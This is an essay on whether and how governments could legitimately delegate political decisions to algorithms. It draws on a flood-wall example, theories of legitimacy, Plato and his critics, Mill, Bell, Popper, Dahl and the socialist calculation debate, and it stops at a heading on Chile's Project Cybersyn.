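# Algorithms as political advisers and rulers: how delegation could be legitimate and how it fails

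## What is delegated, and what legitimacy means

Governments have long delegated work to civil servants, judges, engineers and central bankers. They now also delegate some of it to algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a computer follows to turn inputs into an output. Courts, tax offices, welfare agencies, immigration services and armed forces all use them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that systems that can make decisions with minimal human involvement have spread across many sectors. The legal philosopher John Danaher popularised the term "algocracy" for government organised by algorithms that structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he uses the term neutrally and does not mean machines that seize power.

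The case for going further is old. Plato held that those who know best should govern, and some people now expect machines to know best. Judging this case requires knowing how much a government is handing over and what would give anyone, human or machine, the right to receive it. Delegation here means transferring a political task, anything from gathering information to making the final decision, to another agent or system.

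### Five degrees of delegation

Suppose a city on a river can afford only some of the flood walls it needs, and the council must choose where to build them.

At the lowest degree of delegation, a system only supplies information. For example, an algorithm uses rainfall records, river levels and ground heights to map the streets that would flood. The councillors look at the map, argue and decide. The mapmakers still have some influence, because if the map leaves out basement flats, the councillors probably won't think about them. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), treats shaping people's beliefs as one of the main ways of exercising power, along with acting directly on their interests and changing the options open to them.

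The next degree is recommending, where the system ranks the sites. It puts the old harbour first and the hospital second, and recommends no wall for the allotments. To do this it needs an objective, the quantity or rule an algorithm uses to compare outcomes. Suppose the council has chosen to minimise the expected cost of flood damage. The council must still vote before anyone builds anything.

When the system decides subject to review, it issues the building programme, and contractors start work after thirty days unless the council stops them. This differs only slightly from recommending on an organisation chart, but it means that if the council fails to act, walls are built wherever the system put them instead of not being built at all.

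When the system's decision is final, nobody can stop the work. The council has fixed the budget and the objective in advance, the system's plan binds everyone, and a family left outside the wall cannot appeal to anyone who could change the plan.

Up to this point people have chosen the objective, but at the highest degree of delegation the system sets the goals as well. Suppose two districts compete for the last flood wall, and a flood would completely destroy either one. One has 200 houses worth £1 million each, and the other has 1,000 flats worth £100,000 each. If the aim is to limit property damage, the houses get the wall, because they are worth £200 million in total and the flats £100 million. If the aim is to save as many homes as possible, the flats get it. The city can't work out from hydrology which aim to adopt, and if it delegates the setting of goals, the system makes that choice.

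Engineers have long used scales like this one. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as answer questions. The levels are named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even an observer has told the agent what to work on. The scale therefore leaves out goal-setting, which is arguably the step that matters most for a political community.

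Feng and colleagues also point out that how much a system does without its user's involvement is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Similarly, a city can buy a better flood model without agreeing to let it make any decisions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers more often describe these arrangements by whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines these terms for armed robots. A robot with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot needs no human input.

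Danaher extends the terms to government, using tax enforcement as his example. An in-the-loop system picks people to audit only when an official asks it to, and an out-of-the-loop system does everything itself. His on-the-loop case is less clear, because the system issues recommendations and even arrest warrants by itself, but they take effect only if officials choose to carry them out.

A cleaner test is what happens if the person does nothing. If the action doesn't go ahead, the person is in the loop. If it does, the person is on the loop if they could have stopped it and out of the loop if they couldn't. So a council that receives information or recommendations is in the loop, a council with thirty days to object is on it, and a council bound by the system's plan is out of it. There is no loop term for setting goals, because the vocabulary describes only control over actions.

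Papers differ in how they use the labels for human oversight. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) uses "human-over-the-loop" for an example in which a nurse must approve or override a model's verdict on a patient's emergency care before anyone acts on it. The same nurse would be "in the loop" under the definition in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), which reserves that term for systems that take no action without human approval. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. They point out that it comes from remotely controlled machinery, where sensors send signals to a controller and the controller sends commands back. Decisions about loans or hospital beds have no such circuit, and the phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify what the human can see, when they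 can step in, or whether stepping in changes anything.

That criticism seems right for public decisions. The labels specify little beyond who has the formal power to act or to stop an action. Human Rights Watch allowed for this in 2012 by counting a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is very limited. Similarly, if a council approves all of a system's recommended flood plans without reading them, the system is in practice making the decisions.

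### Four kinds of system

The kind of system also matters. The simplest follows fixed rules that a person has written out in full, such as building a wall wherever it would cost less than the damage it would prevent over fifty years, starting with the largest saving. Anyone with the figures can recalculate the answer by hand.

A predictive model learns its rule from data. Engineers give it records of past floods, and it finds the patterns that went with flooding and estimates each street's probability of flooding. American courts have used the same technique on people. COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges consult the score when deciding on detention before trial. Some predictive models can be explained in ordinary language. Others combine factors in ways too complex for that, and Danaher warns that a human reviewer may then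 be badly placed to second-guess the result, even if the system formally includes one. Opacity is the usual term for people's inability to follow the grounds for a decision, whether or not anyone is keeping those grounds secret.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text and produce text. A model could read four hundred objections from residents, summarise them, and draft the council's recommendation and the reasons for it. The British government has trialled GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT, to answer the public's questions about government services.

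Much of the philosophical argument concerns a hypothetical AI that is more capable than any human at all the work of governing, from hydrology and budgets to settling disputes between districts. It is easy to attribute this system's abilities to the ones a city can buy today. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a 2025 judgement that even fully autonomous AI agents, a narrower goal, are not yet in operation, though that judgement could quickly become outdated.

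Even a crude fixed rule can make final decisions, as in the car leases Lazar mentions, under which software disables the vehicle as soon as the driver misses a payment. The kind of system therefore doesn't determine how much is delegated, but it does affect who holds the power. Lazar reasons that when a machine applies rules people wrote, the people who installed it hold power over those subject to it. When its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it runs at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control, he thinks the machine itself may exercise power, and he considers chatbots fairly clear cases already. That conclusion seems premature, since the firms behind chatbots can retrain or withdraw them, and Lazar himself describes OpenAI's safety rules as a way of using a model to govern its users.

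### Legitimacy, and the belief in it

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines power as the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect the interests of others. For example, someone who can decide alone where a flood wall goes has power over the families whose homes it would leave unprotected. Legitimacy is what makes it morally permissible for someone to hold such power. Authority is more specific. It is a right to give directives that others have a duty to follow. Many philosophers think legitimacy and authority go together, but some do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) cites Ronald Dworkin for the view that a state may be permitted to issue commands that its citizens have no obligation to obey.

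Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a power is legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy in this sense because belief in an order helps explain why people obey it, and many social scientists have followed him. But the belief can be false. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated decisions, because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day, computation gives an impression of objectivity, and firms often keep the workings secret. A survey finding that most residents trusted the flood algorithm would be useful to the council, since a system that nobody trusts will not last long, but it would not show whether the council had any right to use the algorithm.

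Some political theorists find this separation too sharp. David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that a power relationship is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. On this view, a philosopher judging legitimacy must consider what the people in question believe, though an opinion poll could not settle the matter.

Fairness, accuracy and efficiency are also distinct from legitimacy. An accurate system gets the facts right, an efficient one uses little time and money, and a fair one distributes its results, or runs its procedure, equitably. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that none of these qualities gives anyone the right to decide. In their example, you are much better with money than a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. You care about the friend, would make better choices about their finances and would go about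 it properly, but you still have no right to take over their bank account.

The example shows that being good at a decision doesn't by itself entitle someone to make it; that takes a further argument. But the example is perhaps a little too persuasive, because the money belongs to the friend, who is the obvious person to decide what to do with it. A flood wall has no such owner, so somebody must decide for the whole city, and skill seems more relevant to choosing who that is than to choosing who controls the friend's bank account.

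Stone and Mittelstadt require a new justification only when an algorithm creates a new relation of power. In their view, an elected council that already has the legal power to site flood walls keeps that power when it buys software. Their example of a new relation is Northpointe, which designed COMPAS and so gained an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. A vendor who quietly picks property value as the measure of flood damage gains a similar influence over the two districts.

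### Who, how and what

Lazar asks three questions about any exercise of power: who holds it, how they use it, and for what ends. For the flood walls, the first question is whether the council, a regional river authority or the software company is entitled to choose the sites. The second is whether residents get notice and reasons, whether the planners treat like cases alike, and whether anyone can challenge the plan and remove officials who persistently abuse their position. The third is whether the purpose is, for example, to save lives or to raise the value of a councillor's land.

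A good answer to one question does not settle the others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted to use phone apps to help trace the contacts of infected people, but the apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple controlled. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance. He objects that two companies made a decision for everyone that belonged to the public health authorities of democracies.

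Lazar calls the "how" standard procedural legitimacy and the "who" standard proper authority, whereas Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" only for the "who" question. They accept that ends and manner also affect what a power-holder may do. For example, they observe that apartheid South Africa had no right to rule but could still justifiably enforce its law against murder. The value of preventing murder justified that use of power but did not make the regime any more legitimate.

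### Results, procedures, or both

Philosophers disagree about what makes a procedure for public decisions legitimate. On the instrumental view, a procedure is legitimate only to the degree that it produces good results, such as less crime or fewer flooded homes. Danaher doubts that anyone holds this view in its pure form, but Richard Arneson and Steven Wall seem to come close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that institutions are legitimate to the degree that they approach an ideal egalitarian distribution, and that giving up political equality does not reduce legitimacy if it brings society closer to that ideal. An instrumentalist has no objection in principle to letting an algorithm make final decisions if it produces better results.

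Pure proceduralists hold that a decision's legitimacy depends only on how it was made. They argue that people will keep disagreeing about which outcomes are good, so the most anyone can ask for is a fair way to settle the disagreement. David Estlund replies that flipping a coin is also fair. Thomas Christiano and others answer that democracy is fair in a way that coin flips are not, because only democracy publicly treats people as equals. On this view, a flood plan that residents had no part in making is defective even if it works perfectly.

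Mixed views count both results and procedure. Danaher prefers a mixed view because each pure view has consequences that few people would accept. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure mattered, a process that plainly led to bad decisions would be beyond criticism so long as it treated everyone with respect and let them take part. Danaher uses the mixed view to argue that government by algorithm may do well on results while people lose the ability to take part in public decisions and understand them.

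Which of these views someone holds affects which arguments about legitimacy they will accept. Stone and Mittelstadt reject instrumentalism when they say that good ends and good methods cannot entitle anyone to power. They look for that entitlement in consent, in reasons that all citizens could accept, or in democratic authorisation. An instrumentalist does not share this starting point, so the example of the friend with the bank account will not persuade them. The mixed view is easier to accept than either pure one, but it has no fixed rule for weighing outcomes against procedure. If the algorithm's plan would protect fifty more homes from flooding than the plan that came out of public hearings, a mixed theorist has to decide whether that is enough to justify choosing the algorithm's plan.

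## Plato's argument for rule by the wise, and the replies to it

The oldest full defence of choosing rulers for their knowledge is in Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), a dialogue from about 375 BC in which the character Socrates describes an ideal city. He says that the troubles of cities will not end until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers, and he expects to be laughed at for saying so. At the time, Athens, which had executed the real Socrates in 399 BC, chose most of its officials by lot and decided policy in an assembly open to all male citizens.

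### The argument and the ship

Socrates never sets the argument out as a list, but it comes down to this:

1. Ruling is a skill, as navigation and medicine are, and its purpose is the good of the people in its care.
2. The skill depends on knowing what is truly just and good, and few people can acquire that knowledge.
3. Whoever has a skill should exercise it, and people who lack it should follow the skilled person's directions.
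4. Philosophers can acquire this knowledge, and with the right upbringing they can also have the experience and good character that ruling requires.
5. Therefore philosophers should rule.

Plato defends much of this by describing a ship. Its owner, who stands for the Athenian people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf, sees badly and knows little about navigation. The sailors, who stand for the politicians, fight over the helm. None of them has studied navigation, and they threaten to cut to pieces anyone who says it can be taught. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take command and feast on the stores, and they praise as a master navigator whoever is best at persuading him. One man aboard has studied the seasons, winds and stars, and the sailors call him a useless stargazer. He will not beg them for the helm. Plato thinks it natural for the sick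 to go to the doctor's door, and for people who need governing to go to someone who knows how to govern.

The comparison is a good argument against rule by the sailors, since getting hold of the helm and steering are different abilities, and an owner who can't tell them apart will often pick the wrong man. It is a weaker argument for rule by the pilot. The philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in *Plato's Political Analogies* (1956) that a pilot knows how to reach a port but has no special knowledge of which port the ship should make for. The city with one flood wall left to build is likewise choosing a goal when it decides whether to save property or homes.

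Plato answers that philosophers know the destination too. They look to an unchanging standard of goodness, as a painter looks at a model, and make the laws resemble it. His argument therefore depends on whether such knowledge exists and whether anyone can have it. Someone can reject Plato's metaphysics and still think that some political goals are better than others, so the idea of such knowledge isn't absurd. But anyone can check a pilot by seeing whether the ship arrives, and there is no comparable check on someone who claims to know what a city should aim at.

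The claim that skilled people should direct everyone else needs a separate defence. David Estlund has attacked this step, and Jason Brennan, who favours rule by the politically competent, tries to argue for his view without relying on it.

Socrates also has to show that wise people will be good people. He compares desire to a stream. If most of the water runs into one channel, less runs into the others, so someone who longs for knowledge will care little about money. Adeimantus, one of his listeners, objects that most people who stay in philosophy too long are seen to turn into cranks or rogues, and that even the best of them become useless. Socrates agrees. He uses the ship to explain that the good ones are useless because nobody will make use of them. The rogues, he says, are gifted young people whom wealth, family connections and the applause of crowds have spoiled. Bad surroundings harm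 the gifted more than others, as bad soil harms a vigorous seed more than a weak one. If he is right, the people best suited to ruling are also the most dangerous when their upbringing goes wrong.

### Safeguards for the guardians

This is why so much of the *Republic* concerns the upbringing of the rulers, whom Plato calls guardians. Their elders watch them from childhood and test them with hardship, fear and pleasure, to see whether they keep believing that they must do what is best for the city. At about twenty, after two or three years of physical training, the best of them study how the kinds of mathematics they learned as children fit together. Those who pass a further selection at thirty spend five years on dialectic, the disciplined examination of ideas through argument. Socrates won't allow it earlier, because young people who have just learned to refute others treat it as a game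 and end up believing nothing. They then spend fifteen years in military commands and junior offices. At fifty, those who have passed every test come to understand goodness itself, and they then take turns governing, reluctantly and out of duty. Women can become guardians on the same terms as men.

Plato doesn't trust the guardians with property, even after their education. They may own only what is strictly necessary, and may not have a house or storeroom that others can't enter. They eat together like soldiers in a camp, live on a fixed wage that just covers the year, and may not touch gold or silver. If they acquired land and money, Socrates says, they would become enemies and tyrants of the other citizens, like watchdogs that attack the sheep. When Glaucon protests that the guardians have had a good education, Socrates replies that he can't be so confident of that.

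The last safeguard is a story, usually called the noble lie. The citizens are to believe that the earth gave birth to all of them, which makes them brothers, and that the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates asks whether there is any way to make the citizens believe this, and Glaucon answers that the first generation could not, but their descendants might.

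Scholars disagree about what the noble lie is for. In the usual interpretation, it is aimed mainly at the lowest class, to manufacture their consent. Rachel Barney calls this reading "Farabian" and rejects it in *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'* (2022). The text gives her some support, since Socrates wants to persuade the rulers first, and the story requires them to demote any of their own children who have brass or iron in the soul. Schwartz, in *Falsehood and Lies in Plato's Political Thought*, argues that the story removes a threat to the philosophers' legitimacy by making their special upbringing look like a fact of nature. The rulers also deceive in other ways. Baima, in *Republic 382A–D* (2017), finds the rigged lottery for sexual partners the most disturbing case, because it lets the rulers arrange who has children with whom while everyone else blames luck.

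Whichever interpretation is right, the noble lie makes citizens believe that their rulers are legitimate, while the argument for philosopher-rulers was supposed to establish that they actually are. Plato evidently didn't expect most citizens to accept that argument on its merits.

### Law as the second-best course

The main speaker in Plato's *Statesman* (Harold North Fowler's translation, 1925), a later dialogue, is a visitor from Elea in southern Italy who pushes the comparison with medicine further than Socrates does. He says a doctor is someone who heals by knowledge, whether or not the patient agreed to surgery and whether or not the doctor followed written rules. In the same way, he argues, the only true government is rule by people with political knowledge, with or without laws and with or without their subjects' consent. They may even kill or banish citizens if that makes the city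 better. Very few people could qualify. The visitor's companion observes that a city of a thousand could not produce fifty first-rate players of draughts, let alone fifty kings.

The companion, a young man also called Socrates, doesn't object to the killing and banishing but finds it hard to accept government without laws. The visitor explains that a law is a simple rule, while people differ and human life is always changing. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who forbids anyone to depart from his orders or even question them, when something better has turned up. Lawmakers work like trainers who set a whole class the same exercises because they can't attend to each body separately. A doctor going abroad leaves written instructions, but if he comes home early and finds that conditions have changed, it would be ridiculous for him to insist on them. The same complaint applies to any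 rule fixed in advance, including one a computer follows.

The visitor then defends obedience to law. He imagines citizens so tired of crooked doctors and sea captains that they vote on how to treat the sick and sail ships. They carve the results on tablets, choose people by lot to apply them, and prosecute anyone who investigates whether they are right. Medicine and navigation would die out, he says, but it would be even worse if an official with no knowledge beyond what is on the tablets ignored them for money or to please a friend. Laws at least draw on long experience. Cities do not produce kings as a hive produces its ruler, with a body and mind suited to the position from birth, so where nobody has the true ruler's knowledge, the second-best course is to let no one break the laws.

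The best and worst governments in this ranking look alike to their citizens, because both the wise ruler and the tyrant set the law aside and claim to know better, though only the wise ruler does. Citizens who can't tell the two apart have a good reason to insist on the law, even if their ruler is in fact wise.

Plato moves further from the *Republic* in the *Laws* (R. G. Bury's translation, 1926), probably his last work, in which three old men walking across Crete plan the constitution of a new colony. One of them, an unnamed Athenian, tells a myth in which the god Cronus knew that no human being could have unaccountable control of all human affairs without becoming arrogant and unjust. Just as people don't put oxen in charge of oxen, Cronus set daemons, who were nobler than humans, to rule over cities, and they brought abundant peace and justice. Now that the daemons have gone, the Athenian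 concludes, people should imitate that age by obeying the reason in themselves, which they call law. He says the colony's highest office should go to whoever best obeys the laws, and he calls its magistrates servants of the laws.

This change of mind was limited. The Athenian still says that the best constitution arises when the greatest power and wisdom meet in the same person. Later he adds that anyone born able both to see what is best for a city and always to do it would need no laws, because no law is superior to knowledge. Plato gave up the expectation, at least for practical planning, that a human being could hold such power and stay good.

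### Aristotle's replies

Aristotle, who spent about twenty years in Plato's school, answers the argument in Book III of his *Politics*. He argues that many people, none of them outstanding, may judge better together than the best few do, as a feast to which everyone brings a dish can be better than one that a single person pays for. Different listeners notice different parts of a piece of music, and together they take in the whole. Aristotle doesn't think this holds for every crowd, since he considers some hardly better than animals. He also thinks ordinary citizens should elect officials and examine their conduct, but not hold the highest offices.

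A Platonist could object that only a doctor can tell whether another doctor has treated a patient correctly, so only experts should choose and examine officials. Aristotle answers that the maker of a thing is often not its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook.

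This reply is strong, but it covers less than it seems to. A householder can know that the roof leaks without knowing why, and nobody can judge from experience a flood wall that the council is still planning. Judging by use works best afterwards, which suits Aristotle's proposal that citizens should examine what officials have done. The reply also allows an expert to ask householders about the leaks and then decide alone. It gives people a share in power only if they both supply information and judge how well the builder has responded.

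In setting out the case against absolute kings, Aristotle also turns Plato's comparison with medicine against him. Doctors are paid to cure people and have little reason to treat them badly, whereas officials do many things out of spite or favouritism. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would prefer treatment from a textbook. On this account, law is reason without desire, while putting a human being in charge brings a wild animal into government, because appetite and anger distort the judgement of even the best rulers. Aristotle admits that general rules leave gaps, and he would rely on officials educated by the law to fill them.

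Aristotle does not rule out kings altogether. If one person so far surpassed everyone else in virtue and political ability that no comparison was possible, that person would be like a god among humans, and Aristotle thinks the others should gladly obey. Like Plato, he doubts human rulers but leaves room for a superhuman one.

### Al-Farabi, Mill and Bell

The philosopher al-Farabi, who died in 950, carried Plato's idea into the Islamic world in *The Virtuous City*. His ideal ruler is both a philosopher, who grasps the truth by proof, and a prophet, who can put it into images and laws for people who can't follow the proofs. Al-Farabi lists twelve natural qualities for this ruler, including a good memory, eloquence and indifference to money, and admits that they rarely occur together. He therefore allows a lesser ruler who preserves the laws of earlier ones and extends them to new cases. If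 no one person has all the abilities this lesser role requires, two or more can govern jointly, so long as one of them is wise. He thinks a city whose government has no wisdom will eventually perish. Dividing the qualities among several people was an improvement on Plato, who wanted every guardian to have all of them.

John Stuart Mill wanted the wise to have more influence than others, but not to rule alone. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that nearly every adult should have a vote and that better-educated people should have several. Two years earlier he had suggested a scale, with one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor. He wanted poor people to be able to earn the extra votes by examination, and he opposed granting them for wealth as such.

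Mill also held that the extra votes must never let the educated outvote everyone else. In a district with 1,000 labourers and 200 professionals, giving each professional six votes would produce 1,200 votes against the labourers' 1,000, so Mill would have had to lower the number. He worried that any class with a majority, educated or not, would pass laws in its own interest. His scheme is still weak because it uses occupation as evidence of political judgement. A surgeon may know nothing about tariffs, and a labourer knows things about factory conditions that the surgeon doesn't. Many graduates in Britain could cast a second vote in university constituencies until Parliament abolished this form of plural voting in 1948.

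In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel Bell makes the best-known recent case for selecting rulers by ability. He thinks elections work well for villages, where voters know the candidates and the issues are fairly simple. He wants the middle levels of government to experiment with policies. At the top, where problems are complex and affect people who have no vote, such as foreigners and future generations, he wants leaders who have passed examinations and whose work in lower posts has been assessed over decades. They should have intellectual ability, social skill and virtue. He says China's system partly follows this ideal but often falls short of it, and that its main dangers are corruption, rigidity and doubtful legitimacy.

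The evidence conflicts on how far China promotes officials by merit. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to win promotion. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012), who studied membership of the Communist Party's Central Committee, found no sign that the party rewarded growth with higher rank, but found that connections to senior leaders helped. Even the more favourable result concerns competence and is little evidence of virtue, since an official can raise growth for selfish reasons. Plato's guardians, by contrast, had to pass tests of character. China's legislature also removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, so the limit failed to restrain the leadership.

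### Popper's question and Dahl's critique

Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) during the Second World War and held Plato partly responsible for the tradition behind modern tyranny. His most useful objection is to Plato's question of who should rule. It is hard not to answer "the best" or "the wisest", and the discussion then moves on to finding them. Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and that it was sensible to prepare for bad ones. He proposed asking how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He cared most about the distinction between governments that people can remove without bloodshed, for example by an election, and those they can remove only by revolution.

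This changes what a defender of rule by the wise has to prove. Suppose experts would decide better than voters nine times out of ten. That is a good answer to Plato's question, but Popper would want to know what happens the tenth time and who can correct the mistake. Popper also distrusted training schemes for future leaders, because the authorities who run them tend to prefer people who agree with them, whereas good thinking requires being willing to criticise authority. That objection applies to Bell's ladder of promotions as much as to Plato's fifty-year course.

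Popper's question doesn't exclude expert rule entirely. A city could appoint expert governors and keep the power to dismiss them, as many countries do with central bankers. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl distinguished this kind of delegation from "guardianship", which is rule by a minority whom its defenders hold to be superior in knowledge and virtue. He treated guardianship as democracy's most serious rival. Someone who follows a doctor's advice can still refuse the operation or find a different doctor. Citizens can likewise leave many decisions to experts while keeping final control, but under guardianship they would give up that control.

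Dahl then questions whether anyone has the knowledge that would justify such a step. Governing requires moral judgement about ends and technical knowledge of means, and expertise in one is no sign of ability in the other. Even experts in means are laypeople outside their own fields. Technical knowledge also can't settle how much risk to take. Suppose one flood plan is certain to protect 100 homes, while another has an even chance of protecting 220 or none. A hydrologist can work out that the second plan protects 110 homes on average, but hydrology can't determine whether the city should risk protecting none.

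He also doubts that guardians would stay virtuous once nobody could remove them. This worry, which led Plato to ban property and later to fall back on the rule of law, is about human beings. To see how much of the case against guardianship depends on it, we can suppose that the daemons of the myth came back, wise and incapable of greed. Some people now hope that advanced AI could fill their role.

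Several objections would then lose their force. There would be no need to keep the rulers from gold, and Aristotle's objection about the wild animal would no longer apply. His point about the householder would weaken too, because patient daemons could ask everyone about their roofs and act on the answers. Dahl's point about risk would still partly hold. The daemons could find out how each citizen feels about taking risks with the flood walls, but citizens would disagree, and someone would have to decide how to weigh the cautious against the bold. The daemons may know the correct answer if there is one, but if there isn't, they would be choosing for everybody, and their wisdom wouldn't give them the right to do that.

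One of Mill's objections applies even to a faultless ruler. In the same book that proposes plural votes, he imagines a good and all-seeing despot and asks what kind of people would grow up under him. They would have no reason to think about public affairs, since their thinking would change nothing, and he expected their minds and their concern for one another to shrink. A better despot would give them even less reason to make the effort. Plato raises a similar concern in the *Statesman*, where the visitor describes the age of Cronus but won't say whether people were happier then than now until he knows what they did with their leisure. If they used it for philosophy, they were far happier, but they may only have eaten, drunk and told each other stories. Mill's prediction could be wrong, since people freed from the work of governing might put their energy into science or local clubs.

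Popper's worry also still applies, because it concerns the people who choose the ruler as much as the ruler. In the myth, a god appointed daemons he already knew. A city without such a god would have to choose its daemons from candidates who all claimed to be wise and good, and who might understand far more than the people judging them. The city would be safest if it kept a way to dismiss them, but then they would not be guardians in Dahl's sense.

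## Can a central system know enough to govern?

Even a wise and unselfish ruler needs information. To decide whether to build a flood wall, Plato's daemons would need to know whose cellars flood, how much cement can be delivered by March, and what people would give up to have the wall. For two centuries, people who wanted engineers or planners to govern have claimed that science could supply such knowledge. Their critics have replied that no central office could collect it.

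### Government by engineers

The French writer Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) wanted scientists and industrialists to run the country. In 1819 he asked his readers to imagine that France suddenly lost its 3,000 best scientists, artists, engineers, bankers, farmers and craftsmen. He wrote that the nation would need at least a generation to recover. Then he imagined it losing 30,000 other people, including the king's brother, the ministers, the bishops, the judges and the 10,000 richest landowners. He thought the French would be sorry, because they are kind, but that the state would come to no harm. The authorities prosecuted him, but a jury acquitted him.

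Saint-Simon thought that once a nation took production as its goal, politics would become a technical subject. Friedrich Engels later described the same hope as replacing the government of persons with the administration of things.

The American Technocracy movement worked out in detail what engineers would administer. Its leader, Howard Scott, became briefly famous in the winter of 1932–33, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. He wanted specialists promoted from within each industry to run the continent without elections or money. They would add up the energy used to produce goods and services, set some aside for public needs, and share out the rest equally as energy certificates. To get an item, a person would hand over certificates for the energy used to make it. Nobody could save certificates or give them away, and the engineers would use the spent ones as a running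 record of what people wanted.

The record of spending was a clever idea, but energy is a poor unit for prices because it accounts for only one scarce resource. If a violin and a sack of cement took the same energy to make, they would cost the same number of certificates, although almost anyone can learn to mix cement and very few people can make a good violin.

### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had described the general problem in 1920. Suppose a city can build a flood wall from 1,000 tonnes of steel or 8,000 tonnes of concrete. Engineers can show that both walls would hold back the river, but which one is cheaper depends on what else people could do with the steel and the concrete. When railways, shipyards and builders all bid for steel, its price reflects what it is worth to them. If the state owns every steelworks and every business that uses steel, nobody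 buys or sells it, so it has no market price. Mises accepted that households under socialism could still trade consumer goods, but his objection concerned the materials and machines used to make them. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) quotes his 1922 remark that not even "the greatest genius ever born" could compare all the possible methods of production without calculations based on prices.

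The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could imitate the market. It would announce a price for every material. Managers would be told to use the cheapest combination of inputs and to increase output until making one more unit cost as much as it sold for. Suppose the board prices steel at £500 a tonne, and users order 120,000 tonnes while the mills offer 100,000. The board raises the price to £550. Some builders switch to concrete and the mills offer more, so the shortage shrinks. The board keeps adjusting the price until the shortage disappears. It doesn't need to know how anyone makes or uses steel, only whether there is a shortage or a surplus. Friedrich Hayek, Mises's ally, objected that a board would change prices too slowly and couldn't sensibly list a price for every machine built to order.

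Economists had already shown that the prices that balance supply and demand are the solution to a large set of simultaneous equations, and Hayek and Lionel Robbins had argued that nobody could solve so many. Lange's trial and error avoided that difficulty. But in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) objected that nobody has all the relevant information about resources, methods and preferences, because it exists as fragments in the minds of millions of people. If someone did have it all, he wrote, the rest would be pure logic.

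Hayek was thinking more of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" than of scientific knowledge, which a committee of experts might hold. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. This knowledge may be out of date within a day, and officials lose it when they compile statistics, because they have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Prices let people use it without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce and its price rises, manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

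Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but couldn't list the signs. By contrast, a farmer who knows which corner of a field drains badly could write that down.

Hayek went on to argue that competition creates knowledge as well as using it. Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. A planner in 1978 could not have learned that the public wanted a Walkman, because hardly anyone did yet. A central system could run its own trials, but it would have to choose which ideas to try, and the surveys would have given it reason not to try the Walkman.

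Markets still fail in some cases. Flood walls are a standard example, because a wall protects the whole street and each household can hope that the neighbours will pay for it.

Lange returned to the debate in an essay that appeared in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the age of electronics, slow and prone to swings that ruin people along the way. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he kept the market for consumer goods, where planners would have to check the computer's forecasts against sales. But he thought markets could never guide long-term investment as computers could, because today's prices reflect today's conditions, which a large investment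 changes. He wanted planners to choose a goal, such as the fastest growth in national income, and calculate the prices that would fit it.

Lange was answering the objection about solving equations. His answer is much weaker against Hayek's 1945 article, because someone still has to supply the numbers for those equations.

### Chile's Project Cybersyn

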